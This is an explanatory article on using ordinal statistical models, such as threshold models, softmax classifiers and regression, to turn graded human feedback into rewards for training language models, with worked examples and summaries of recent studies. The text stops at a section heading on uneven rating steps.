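# Ordinal statistical models for learning rewards from graded human feedback

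## Grades, rewards and three ways to read a grade

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, mostly large language models, on people's judgements of the systems' output. Those judgements are often grades on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, or "slightly better" and "much better". Training needs numbers, but the distances between the labels on such a scale are unknown. Ordinal statistical models treat the labels as ordered categories and estimate the distances from the data. Developers of language models have mostly not used these models, although economists, psychologists and biostatisticians have relied on them for decades.

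### Collecting grades

Raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users. A rater who sees one response at a time gives it a grade. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a five-point scale on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. A rater who sees two responses to the same prompt gives a graded comparison, a label that records which is better and by how much. The comparison scale may have five steps, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or eight steps with no midpoint, which rules out ties. Some datasets use words for the steps. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better".

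Either way, the dataset stores each grade as a single integer, so a 4 can mean "good" in one file and "B is better than A" in another.

Developers then usually discard part of the information. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to record which response was preferred in a graded comparison and drop how strongly it was preferred. Developers often discard information from single grades too. To build training pairs, they can match the highest-graded response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-graded one, as the makers of the UltraFeedback dataset did. This produces the same kind of training example from a 5 and a 4 as from a 5 and a 1.

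### What the reward is for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Engineers usually build it by adding a small final layer to a language model, and they train it on human feedback so that its rewards can be used in place of raters' judgments. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) of the difference between their rewards. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction.

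The simplest use of a reward model's score is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first, and raising its score to 700 would not change that.

Rejection sampling also trains the language model on the highest-scoring responses. Engineers can pick these separately for each prompt or from one pool covering all prompts. Pooling requires scores to be comparable across prompts as well as within each one. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each, the five highest-scoring responses overall include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

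Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. The policy, which is the model under training, writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with good scores more likely and responses with bad scores less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on how far the score is from what is typical for the policy. Engineers also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts away from the model it started as, and the balance between reward and penalty depends on the reward's units. A score of 700 in place of 0.7 would therefore make a great difference.

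### Two responses to compare

In this example, many raters have graded two responses, A and B, from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage who chose each grade.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 1 | 6 | 24 | 69 |
| Response B | 9 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 63 |

The ten percentages do not show which response deserves the higher reward unless we first decide what kind of thing a grade is. A has the higher average grade, 4.61 against 4.13, and almost nobody disliked it, while 16 per cent of raters gave B a 1 or a 2. But most raters gave B the top grade too, and because the scale stops at 5, they could not record how much they liked it. B may be a bold answer that some people hate and others love, while A is one that nearly everyone finds pleasant.

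### Three readings, three sets of permitted relabellings

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. Its test case was a loudness scale that Stevens had helped to devise. After seven years of debate, the members were as divided as when they began, mainly over what "measurement" means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed to count any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement, and to classify each scale by which relabellings leave it as useful as before. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, which works equally well in inches and in centimetres, so a sound conclusion about length should not depend on the choice of unit.

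Applied to grades, the test separates three readings.

On the nominal reading, grades are names for unordered classes. Any one-to-one relabelling preserves their meaning, including one that swaps 1 and 5. Stevens compares such labels to the numbers on football players. An analyst may count how many raters chose each grade and find the most common one, but may do little else with the grades.

On the cardinal reading, grades are numbers with equal steps, so the move from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the move from 4 to 5. We can relabel the grades only by multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Stevens called this an interval scale. Averages and standard deviations make sense on it.

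On the ordinal reading, grades are ordered categories with unknown distances between them. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. Any relabelling that preserves the order is as good as the original, even one that turns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 10, 50. Relabelling doesn't change which grade is the median or any other percentile, but it can change which response has the higher average. For example, if every rater gives one response a 4, and half give another response a 3 while the rest give it a 5, both responses average 4. If the top grade is relabelled as 10, the second response wins by 6.5 to 4, though no rater has changed their opinion. If 3 is instead relabelled as 2, with the grades below it lowered to keep the order, the second response loses by 3.5 to 4.

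| Reading | Permitted relabelling | What 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 may become | Typical summary | Summary for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one | 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 | Commonest grade | 5 and 5 |
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving | 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 | Median | 5 and 5 |
| Cardinal | Shift and positive rescaling | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | Average | 4.61 and 4.13 |

The sets of permitted relabellings are nested, because every shift or rescaling preserves order and every order-preserving relabelling is one-to-one. The cardinal reading therefore assumes the most about the raters, followed by the ordinal and then the nominal. An analyst who assumes too little wastes information that the raters supplied, but assuming too much adds distances between grades that no rater expressed.

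Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal data than later textbooks sometimes suggest. Strictly, such data should not be averaged, and the averages mislead to the extent that the true steps on the scale are unequal. But psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, often with useful results, and Stevens saw no good reason to forbid it. Anyone who trains a reward model on raw grade numbers can offer the same defense, and whether it holds is partly an empirical question.

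### Latent scores, thresholds, likelihood and calibration

The order of the grades is not enough to define a reward, because two responses can both have a median grade of 5, which doesn't tell an optimiser which one to prefer. Threshold models derive a reward by adding a hypothesis about how grades are produced.

Greene and Hensher (2009), in *Modeling Ordered Choices*, explain the hypothesis with Netflix ratings, in which viewers gave the films they rented a grade from 1 to 5. A viewer's liking for a film, called the latent score, is unobserved and varies continuously. The website accepts only whole numbers, so the viewer in effect divides the line of possible scores at four thresholds and reports the segment that contains the score. A score between the second and third thresholds becomes a 3. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, and the end segments have no outer limit, so a 5 can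 stand for anything from "general enjoyment to wild enthusiasm".

Different raters, or one rater on different days, will have different latent scores for the same response. The standard deviation of those scores is the response's spread. The usual threshold model, the cumulative link model, computes the probability of each grade from the response's typical score, the thresholds and an assumed shape for the variation around that score.

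At each of the four possible cuts between neighbouring grades, a larger share of raters placed A above the cut than placed B above it. A's average therefore stays higher than B's under every order-preserving relabelling of the grades. This does not settle the comparison under the ordinal reading, because a relabelling gives the same value to everyone who chose 5. Latent scores can differ a great deal among those raters, and they can differ more for B than for A.

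The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the labels the raters chose. Suppose two raters grade response A, one with a 5 and the other with a 4. A model that puts probability 0.69 on a 5 and 0.24 on a 4 gives this pair of labels a likelihood of 0.69 × 0.24, or about 0.17. A model that puts 0.2 on every grade gives it 0.04. Fitting by maximum likelihood means finding the scores and thresholds that make the whole dataset most probable. Software usually minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the long product into a sum.

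Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities, or predicted grades, and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives grade 5 a probability of 70 per cent, the grade turns out to be 5 in about 70 per cent of cases. A model can rank every response correctly and still be poorly calibrated, for instance by predicting 99 per cent where 70 would be right.

### From handwriting samples to language models

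The hidden scale came from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered judgements such as which of two handwriting specimens is better. An observer shown the same pair twice does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen produces varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and defined a psychological continuum on which this variation follows a normal curve. Impressions of an ambiguous specimen vary more, so Thurstone gave each specimen its own standard deviation. He thought that treating the standard deviations as equal was good enough only for "rather coarse scaling".

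Psychologists applied the same reasoning to grades in the method of successive intervals. People sort items into ordered categories, and the analyst treats the share of an item's judgements in each category as an area under a normal curve, then calculates the category boundaries from those areas. The data determine the category widths, which need not be equal. Stevens scornfully called the normal curve "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", because assuming that shape seemed to turn an ordinal scale into an interval scale. *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* (Adams and Messick, 1957) quotes the passage at length.

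Adams and Messick replied that the assumption of a normal curve can be tested when there is more than one item. Some set of boundaries will turn any single item's shares into a normal curve. With two or more items, the same boundaries have to work for all of them, although each item can have its own centre and spread, and real data can fail that test. They also showed that if the analyst assumes nothing about the shape, every possible dataset fits and the boundaries have an order but no distances. The distances in a threshold model therefore depend on an assumption about shape that data can contradict.

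Statisticians in biology developed threshold models separately. Greene (2013), in *Models for Ordered Choices*, credits Aitchison and Silvey (1957) and Snell (1964) with pioneering the model, and McKelvey and Zavoina (1975) and McCullagh (1980) with its modern form. McKelvey and Zavoina used it to study votes in Congress on a Medicare bill. McCullagh set out a general class of regression models for ordered data that don't require the analyst to assign a number to each category. Researchers have since applied threshold models to bond ratings, injuries in car crashes, insects' resistance to insecticide and pet ownership, with little contact between fields. Greene and Hensher compared their bibliography of more than 500 entries with the list of over 100 in an earlier book on ordinal data and found four items in common.

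*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) pointed to a mismatch between the way developers collect preferences and the way they train reward models. It proposed tying each graded label to a probability, across the population of raters, that one response is better than the other. This assumes that raters' labels are right about that probability on average. The resulting probability model has no thresholds on a latent scale. Afsharrad and colleagues brought such thresholds to reward modelling in 2026, 46 years after McCullagh's paper. They used the difference between two rewards as the latent score and learned the thresholds together with the reward model. They present the result as the "first principled mathematical framework" for graded comparisons in reward modelling, which slightly overstates its novelty given the 2024 proposal, although the learned thresholds are new.

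## Grades as unordered classes

The nominal reading treats grades as unordered classes and assumes the least about raters. The same kind of softmax classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses works on grades without modification. It predicts how raters will grade a response, but it does not measure how good the response is.

### The softmax classifier

A language model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its representation of the text. In an 8-billion-parameter model the list might have 4,096 entries. The classifier holds a separate list of weights for each of the K grades. For grade k it multiplies each entry by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is the grade's logit, z(k). The softmax function converts the K logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

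p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average over the dataset of the log loss, −log p(y), where y is the grade the rater chose. For one label, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the logit for grade k is p(k) − 1 if the rater chose k and p(k) otherwise.

Suppose an untrained classifier gives each of five grades a probability of 0.2, and the rater chose 5. The gradient with respect to the logits is −0.8 for grade 5 and +0.2 for each of the others, so the optimiser raises the logit of grade 5 and lowers the other four equally. It does this even though a 4 would have been nearly right and a 1 badly wrong. If someone swapped the labels 1 and 4 throughout the dataset, training would produce the same model with those two outputs swapped.

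When many raters grade the same response, the average gradient is p(k) minus the share of raters who chose k. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal those shares. A perfect classifier would therefore output the five percentages in response A's row of the earlier table. An optimiser needs a single reward, so someone has to choose how to compute it from these percentages.

### Turning a distribution into a reward

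Three summaries are common: the most likely grade (the mode), the expected grade and the probability of the top grade. Response A beats or ties response B on all three.

For other pairs, the ranking depends on how the grades are summarized. If 55 per cent of raters give response C a 5 and the rest give it a 1, while everyone gives response D a 4, then C has the higher mode and the higher probability of a top grade, but D has the higher expected grade, 4 against 3.2.

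The right summary of a predicted grade distribution depends on what counts as an error. The mode minimises the chance of naming the wrong grade. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the expected grade minimises the average squared error, provided that the predicted distribution has the same average as the raters' grades. But squared error treats a miss of two grades as four times as bad as a miss of one, which assumes that the grades are equally spaced.

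A reward of this kind assigns a value to each grade and averages the values, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The expected grade uses the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the probability of a top grade uses 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. As with the relabelled averages earlier, changing the values can change the winner. If a 5 is worth 10, C beats D. The classifier's training doesn't favour any particular set of values. An engineer who trains a classifier on unordered grades and then takes the expected grade is therefore still treating the grades as cardinal when computing the reward.

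### Equal losses for unequal forecasts

Two forecasts for a response whose true grade is 5 could each put half their probability on 5, with the first putting the remaining half on 4 and the second putting it on 1.

| | Half on 5, half on 4 | Half on 5, half on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Expected grade | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Squared error of the expected grade | 0.25 | 4 |
| Earth mover's distance from the true grade | 0.5 | 2 |

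The log loss, or cross-entropy, also ignores the order of the grades, because it depends only on the probability of the true grade. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, criticize cross-entropy for this and add the squared error of the expected grade to the training loss. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, prefer to compare two distributions of grades by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. They call this measure "ordinal-aware", but it counts distance in grade points, so like the squared error it assumes that the steps between grades are equal.

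The ordered logit accounts for the order of the grades through the form of the model, which limits the forecasts it can make. Its log loss also depends only on the probability of the true grade, so it would score these two forecasts equally, but an ordered logit can hardly ever make the second one. If the thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, a response with a score of 3 has a 50 per cent chance of a 5. The same score and thresholds fix the other probabilities: 38 per cent for a 4, 10 per cent for a 3, 1.6 per cent for a 2 and 0.2 per cent for a 1. With these thresholds, no score puts half the probability on 5 and half on 1.

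### What the extra freedom buys and costs

Sometimes the correct forecast is one that an ordered model rules out. Response B received 63 per cent top grades but also more 1s than 2s. A softmax classifier can reproduce the rows for both A and B exactly, while an ordered logit with one score per response and shared thresholds cannot.

The classifier can also represent effects that reverse along the scale. Suppose blunt humour makes grades of 1 and 5 more likely and the middle grades less likely. The classifier can give humour a positive weight for the two end grades and a negative weight for the rest. In an ordered logit, humour can only move the score up or down, and moving it up always makes a 5 more likely and a 1 less likely.

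Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this freedom in *Diverging Preferences*. They trained a five-way classifier to match the distribution of grades in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 response pairs in which three to five raters grade each response from 1 to 5. They ranked responses by expected grade and measured how divisive a response was by multiplying its probability of a 1 by its probability of a 5. The product is 0 for the first forecast in the table above and 0.25, the largest possible value, for the second.

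Zhang and colleagues tested whether each model could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random divisive pair above a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.648. Reward models that output a single number scored between 0.481 and 0.489, whether they were trained on grades or on preferences. A model that predicted a mean and a variance for each response scored 0.582. The classifier was slightly worse at predicting which response raters preferred, with 65.9 per cent accuracy against 67.5 to 68.4 per cent for the best versions of the others, but with 500 test pairs that gap could be due to chance. Although the classifier treats the grades as unordered, the divisiveness measure uses their order, because it treats 1 and 5 as opposites.

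Treating grades as unordered classes takes more parameters than an ordered logit. Only differences between logits matter, so one grade's weights can be fixed at zero. With five grades and an input vector of 4,096 entries, that leaves 16,388 parameters, compared with 4,100 for the ordered logit. The difference is negligible next to the language model's 8 billion parameters.

The need for more data is a more serious problem. Only labels of grade 2 push up the logit for grade 2. If raters use that grade for 1 per cent of 10,000 labels, there are only 100 positive examples for fitting its 4,097 parameters, and a different sample of raters could give quite different weights. If an attribute never occurs with the rare grade, maximum likelihood fitting can keep lowering that attribute's weight for the grade without converging. An ordered logit uses all 10,000 labels to fit one shared list of weights,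 and the rare grade needs only its own thresholds.

### The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduced the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which treats grades as nominal in its output layer, ordinal in its loss and cardinal in its reward.

The model is a language model with no added layer. The prompt contains the criteria, an instruction to give a score from 1 to 9, and the word "Score:" at the end. The model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) include one for each digit, and rescaling those nine to sum to 1 gives a distribution over ratings. This is a softmax classifier, and its form allows a distribution with two peaks, although the model may have learned the order of the digits from ordinary text.

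Training uses pairs in which a rater chose one response and rejected the other, and needs no grades. If the two ratings are independent draws from the predicted distributions, the probability that the chosen response gets the higher one is

P(chosen wins) = Σ p_chosen(s) × P(rejected response's rating is below s)

with the sum running over s from 1 to 9. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Here order does enter the loss. Only "higher than" matters, so replacing the nine ratings with any other increasing numbers would change nothing. Ties count as failures: if both distributions are flat, the chosen response wins with probability 36/81, or 0.44.

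The paper proves that P(chosen wins) never falls when probability moves from any rating to the next one up for the chosen response, or to the next one down for the rejected response. Training therefore pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, even if both are mediocre. A response stays in the middle because similar responses win some comparisons and lose others, so the output does not predict the grades that raters would give.

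This weakens one of the advantages the paper claims for the model, that a wide distribution signals uncertainty and several peaks can capture disagreement among raters. Suppose the rejected response has a flat distribution. A chosen response with a certain grade of 5 wins with probability 4/9, and so does one with half its probability on 1 and half on 9. The loss is the same in both cases, so this comparison cannot teach the model whether raters agree.

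*Region flooding tuning* is the paper's method for tying ratings to absolute quality. Each response gets an extra label: bad (ratings 1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9). A first version counted only rating pairs inside the labelled regions. When a good response was compared with a bad one, every pair in the three-by-three square counted equally, so nothing favoured a 9 over a 7. Flooding enlarges the square into a triangle, which again pushes ratings towards the ends of the scale. Response pairs without quality labels can stay in the training set.

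The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on about 130,000 examples and tested them on four benchmarks that measure how often a reward model identifies the better response. The table compares their 32-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest of the comparison models, and with two plain classifiers that used the same preference pairs and quality labels.

| Accuracy, per cent | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
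|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, most likely level | 71.0 | 43.9 | 46.6 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| Plain classifier, expected level | 85.4 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| The same with region flooding | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

How a classifier turns its predicted probabilities into a reward matters far more than the loss used to train it. Both plain classifiers predict whether the level is bad, normal or good. Using the expected level as the reward, with the levels valued at 2, 5 and 8, scores 16 points higher than using the most likely level. Adding the pairwise loss and flooding raises the score by another 3.3 points. On PPE Preference, where random guessing would score 50, the classifier that reports the most likely level scores 43.9, which suggests that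 its many ties were counted as errors. Using only the most likely rating also cuts the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model's performance by 8.7 to 17.5 per cent.

Outside models also differ in size, data and method, so comparisons with them don't isolate the effect of the new loss. A cleaner test replaced the new loss with Bradley–Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model. This lowered results by 1.1 to 2.1 per cent across the benchmarks, a modest gain for the new loss.

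Flooding raised scores on PPE Correctness, which uses checkable answers, by 1.1 to 2.1 points at every size, but lowered RewardBench scores at every size and the overall average at three of the four. The paper attributes the declines to noisy quality labels, most of which came from GPT-4o. It also reports averages that exclude RewardBench because of known contamination, and flooding raises those by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

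Better labels, which human experts supplied for role-play conversations, did help. Trained on a mix of these conversations and general data, Bradley–Terry scored 66.3, or 67.9 when the expert labels weighted its loss. The new model scored 68.1 without the labels and 70.2 when flooding used them, so the loss and the labels each contributed about two points. Flooding also improved calibration on RewardBench, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.6 to 5.2 per cent.

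The exact boundaries hardly affected the average, which was 73.8 instead of 73.9 with ratings from 0 to 9 and uneven regions (0–3, 4–5 and 6–9). Although the loss never uses the numbers 1 to 9 as quantities, the reward is the expected rating, which assumes equal steps between them.

### Mean or mode for a language-model judge

Developers often skip the training and prompt an existing language model to grade responses. This LLM judge also assigns a probability to each possible grade, but most users see only the grade it prints.

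A single printed grade is a poor measure of a response's quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled repeated grades from 12 judges on 5,000 prompts. At least one grade in five differed from the judge's most frequent grade, and grades clustered near the top of the scale. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a strictly higher grade only 50.1 per cent of the time, and one InternLM model did so 16.9 per cent of the time.

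In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean of the judgment distribution with its mode across four judges, several prompt formats and two benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges graded single responses from 1 to 9 without first writing out their reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

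Ties explain nearly all of the mean's 4-percentage-point advantage over the mode. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17 per cent of pairs, and each tie scored half a point. The mean picked the better response on 72 per cent of those same pairs, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. On a scale from 1 to 99, the mode still tied on 20 per cent of pairs, while the mean rounded to the nearest whole number tied on only 3 per cent.

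The mean treats grades as equally spaced, but this assumption appears to matter very little. Wang and colleagues also tried a measure that uses only the order of the grades, which is the probability that one response's rating exceeds the other's, minus the probability of the reverse. It scored 87.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 78.9 per cent for Llama, almost the same as the mean. Lowering each mean to penalise the risk of a bad grade did slightly better than either, at 88.4 and 79.9 per cent.

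The order-only measure has a drawback for reward modelling, because it compares two responses without giving either a number. Its comparisons can even form a cycle. For example, three responses might have ratings spread equally over 2, 4 and 9; over 1, 6 and 8; and over 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. No set of rewards can reproduce that cycle. The expected rating is 5 for all three.

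More recent work supports using the mean, or expected grade. Liu and colleagues tested small judges on five scales, ranging from 1–3 to 1–100, and the expected grade agreed better with human rankings than the most likely grade in most usable runs. Each scale came first for some combination of judge and dataset. They also trained a model to combine the judges' grades. Its rank correlation with human grades was 0.263 when it received only their most likely grades, 0.310 with only their expected grades and 0.367 with both. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) also uses the expected grade as the judge's score.

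The mean helps less when the judge's distribution is concentrated on one grade, which tends to happen when the judge writes out its reasoning before grading. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, writing out the reasoning cut the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length. Across the four judges, dropping the reasoning improved the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points on average and the mode's by only 1.4.

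Averaging also does not make an untuned model a good grader. Chiang and colleagues took the expected grade from an untuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and its correlation with the reference grades averaged only 0.247 over four test sets. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy and outputting the most likely grade raised this to 0.488. Fine-tuning on the squared error of the expected grade, and outputting that expected grade, gave 0.623, but this comparison changes both the loss and the way the output grade is chosen.

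A judge's token probabilities are also a weak guide to how often people would agree with it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) checked them on 490 pairwise comparisons. In the comparisons where the token probabilities most strongly favoured response A, they gave A a 98 per cent chance of winning on average, but A won only 61 per cent of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability in words or figures instead reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12.

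## Grades as numbers with equal steps

A reward model can follow the cardinal reading by learning to predict each grade as a number. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that models built this way have topped the RewardBench leaderboard several times.

### Squared-error regression

Like a Bradley–Terry model, a regression reward model has a final layer that uses a single list of weights to turn the representation of the text into one number, r. Training minimises the average of (r − y)², where y is the grade the rater chose. For one label, the gradient with respect to r is 2(r − y). If the current reward is 3, a grade of 4 gives a gradient of −2 and a grade of 5 gives −4. Unlike the softmax classifier, the regression penalises a small error less than a large one, and it measures the error in grade points.

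When many raters grade the same response, the average loss splits into two parts:

average of (r − y)² = (r − m)² + v

Here m is the mean of the grades and v is their variance. The reward affects only the first part, so the best reward is the mean grade, which is 4.61 for response A in the running example and 4.13 for B. The variances, 0.42 for A and 1.79 for B, remain in the loss whatever the reward is, and the model does not store them.

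The expected grades from a perfect softmax classifier would be the same two numbers. The regression needs only about a quarter as many parameters and, like an ordered logit, uses every label to fit them, so rare grades are less of a problem.

Minimising squared error is also maximum likelihood estimation under a model in which grades are normally distributed around the reward with fixed variance. Real grades cannot follow such a distribution. A normal curve with A's mean and variance puts 27 per cent of its area above 5, where there are no grades. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) illustrates the same misfit with fluency grades on a six-point scale. The regression still finds the mean, because the split above holds for any distribution of grades, but the fitted curve poorly predicts how often raters will choose each grade.

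### A reward with a ceiling

A regression model estimates the mean grade, so if the grades run from 1 to 5, its scores usually do too. The final layer doesn't enforce this, and scores can fall outside the range on unfamiliar text. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a regression model on helpfulness grades from 0 to 4 and report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that its scores typically fell within those limits. The rewards of their best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the RewardBench responses.

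Because grades have a fixed range, the same difference in latent score changes the average grade less near the ends of that range. Suppose grades come from the ordered logit described earlier, with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The table shows the average grade at five latent scores.

| Latent score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.00 | 3.95 | 4.68 | 4.94 | 4.99 |

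Each column adds 2 to the latent score. The first step raises the average grade by 0.95 and the last by about 0.05, so a policy trained on the average grade gains about twenty times as much from the first step as from the last, while one trained on the latent score gains equally from both. Neither row is the true measure of quality, since distances on the latent scale depend on the assumed logistic shape. But the choice between them matters more as language models improve, because more of their responses fall on the right-hand side of the table.

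### When relabelling changes the winner

Suppose half the raters give response E a 2 and the other half give it a 5, while everyone gives response F a 3. E has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. Now replace the grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 0, 3, 6, 7, 8. The grades keep their order, but F now has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. The new labels put more distance between a 2 and a 3 than between a 3 and a 5, and nothing in the raters' choices shows this spacing is wrong.

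Whether a relabelling can change the winner depends on the four cuts between neighbouring grades. A response's average is the lowest label plus, for each cut, the size of the step there multiplied by the share of raters who went above it. The difference between two averages is therefore

difference = step 1 × D(1) + step 2 × D(2) + step 3 × D(3) + step 4 × D(4)

where D(k) is the difference between the two shares of raters above cut k. Order-preserving relabellings can change the steps, but every step stays positive. If all the D(k) have the same sign, or are zero, the difference keeps that sign under every relabelling. If some are positive and some negative, a large enough step at the right cut will flip the result.

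| Percentage of raters above the cut | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 | Between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response E | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Response F | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| E minus F | 0 | −50 | +50 | +50 |
| Response A | 100 | 99 | 93 | 69 |
| Response B | 91 | 84 | 75 | 63 |
| A minus B | +9 | +15 | +18 | +6 |

F beats E whenever the step from 2 to 3 is larger than the next two steps combined. B can never beat A, but relabelling can still change the size of A's lead. With the ends of the scale held at 1 and 5, the lead ranges from 0.24 to 0.72, depending on which step gets most of the distance.

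The same test works for the effect of an attribute, such as length or politeness, on the average grade. The analyst fits one regression per cut to predict whether a grade falls above it. If the attribute's coefficient has the same sign in every regression, no relabelling can reverse its effect. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, credit this condition to Kaiser and Vendrik (2023). The condition is exact for ordinary linear regression. For a neural network, it applies to the averages that minimize the training loss, which the fitted network may not match.

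If Finland has a larger share of people than another country above every cut on a happiness scale, it has the higher average however the grades are spaced. The Happier Lives Institute's *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* points out that if happiness grades are merely ordinal, averaging them is meaningless, and it would be incoherent to call Finland the happiest country because its average is 7.889 out of 10. The figure 7.889 would indeed mean nothing, but Finland would still rank above any country for which this condition holds.

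### How uneven the steps are

Many results fail the condition, so it helps to know how unequal the steps must be before a result flips, and how unequal they are in practice. Kaiser and Lepinteur study both questions for surveys of life satisfaction, which economists usually analyse with the same squared-error fit that reward models use.

They measure the unevenness of a relabelling by its cost. To compute it, they rescale the labels so that the steps sum to 1, then divide the standard deviation of the steps by the largest value it could have, which is √(K − 2)/(K − 1) for K grades. The cost is 0 when the steps are equal and 1 when all the distance lies between two neighbouring grades. The relabelling 0, 3, 6, 7, 8 has rescaled steps of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, with a standard deviation of 0.125. The maximum for five grades is 0.433, so the cost is 0.29.

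A gentler relabelling would do. Kaiser and Lepinteur prove that the smallest cost at which an effect disappears is

cost = |effect| / (range × √((K − 2) × V))

provided that the solution leaves every step positive. The effect is the one measured with equal steps, the range is the distance from the lowest to the highest grade, and V is the variance of the effect across the cuts. Large effects are hard to reverse, and effects that vary a lot from cut to cut are easy. For E and F the effect is 0.5, the range is 4 and V is 0.172, which gives a cost of 0.17. The labels that achieve it are 0, 3, 7, 9, 11, which give both responses an average of 7. Any further stretching of the step from 2 to 3 puts F ahead.

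To find out what costs are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States in April 2026. Respondents first graded their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then saw a row of sliders, one for each grade. The two end sliders were fixed, and the rest started in random positions. Respondents moved these until the distances between sliders matched how they had understood the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur used a practice task to check that respondents understood the exercise, and corrected for people who had left the sliders near their starting points.

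The preferred estimate of the average cost is 0.174, almost exactly the cost at which E's lead over F disappears. About 36 per cent of respondents said they had meant the steps to be equal, roughly another third had costs below 0.2, and very few exceeded 0.5. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but it is less mild than it sounds, because sliders set at random would give an average cost of only about 0.3.

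Other methods gave similar estimates. In one, a random half of respondents were told to treat the scale as having equal steps, and the difference between the two groups' answers implied a cost of 0.12. In another, people graded their height from "extremely short" to "extremely tall" and later gave it in feet and inches. Comparing the two implied a cost of 0.14. The same exercise with weight implied 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in the other.

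The methods agree much less about where the wide steps are. In the July 2025 first version of Kaiser and Lepinteur's paper, the instruction experiment found slightly wider steps at the bottom of the scale, while the height question found wider ones at the top. Developers who suspect their raters' steps are uneven therefore can't take a better set of numbers from this research.

### What uneven steps do to published results

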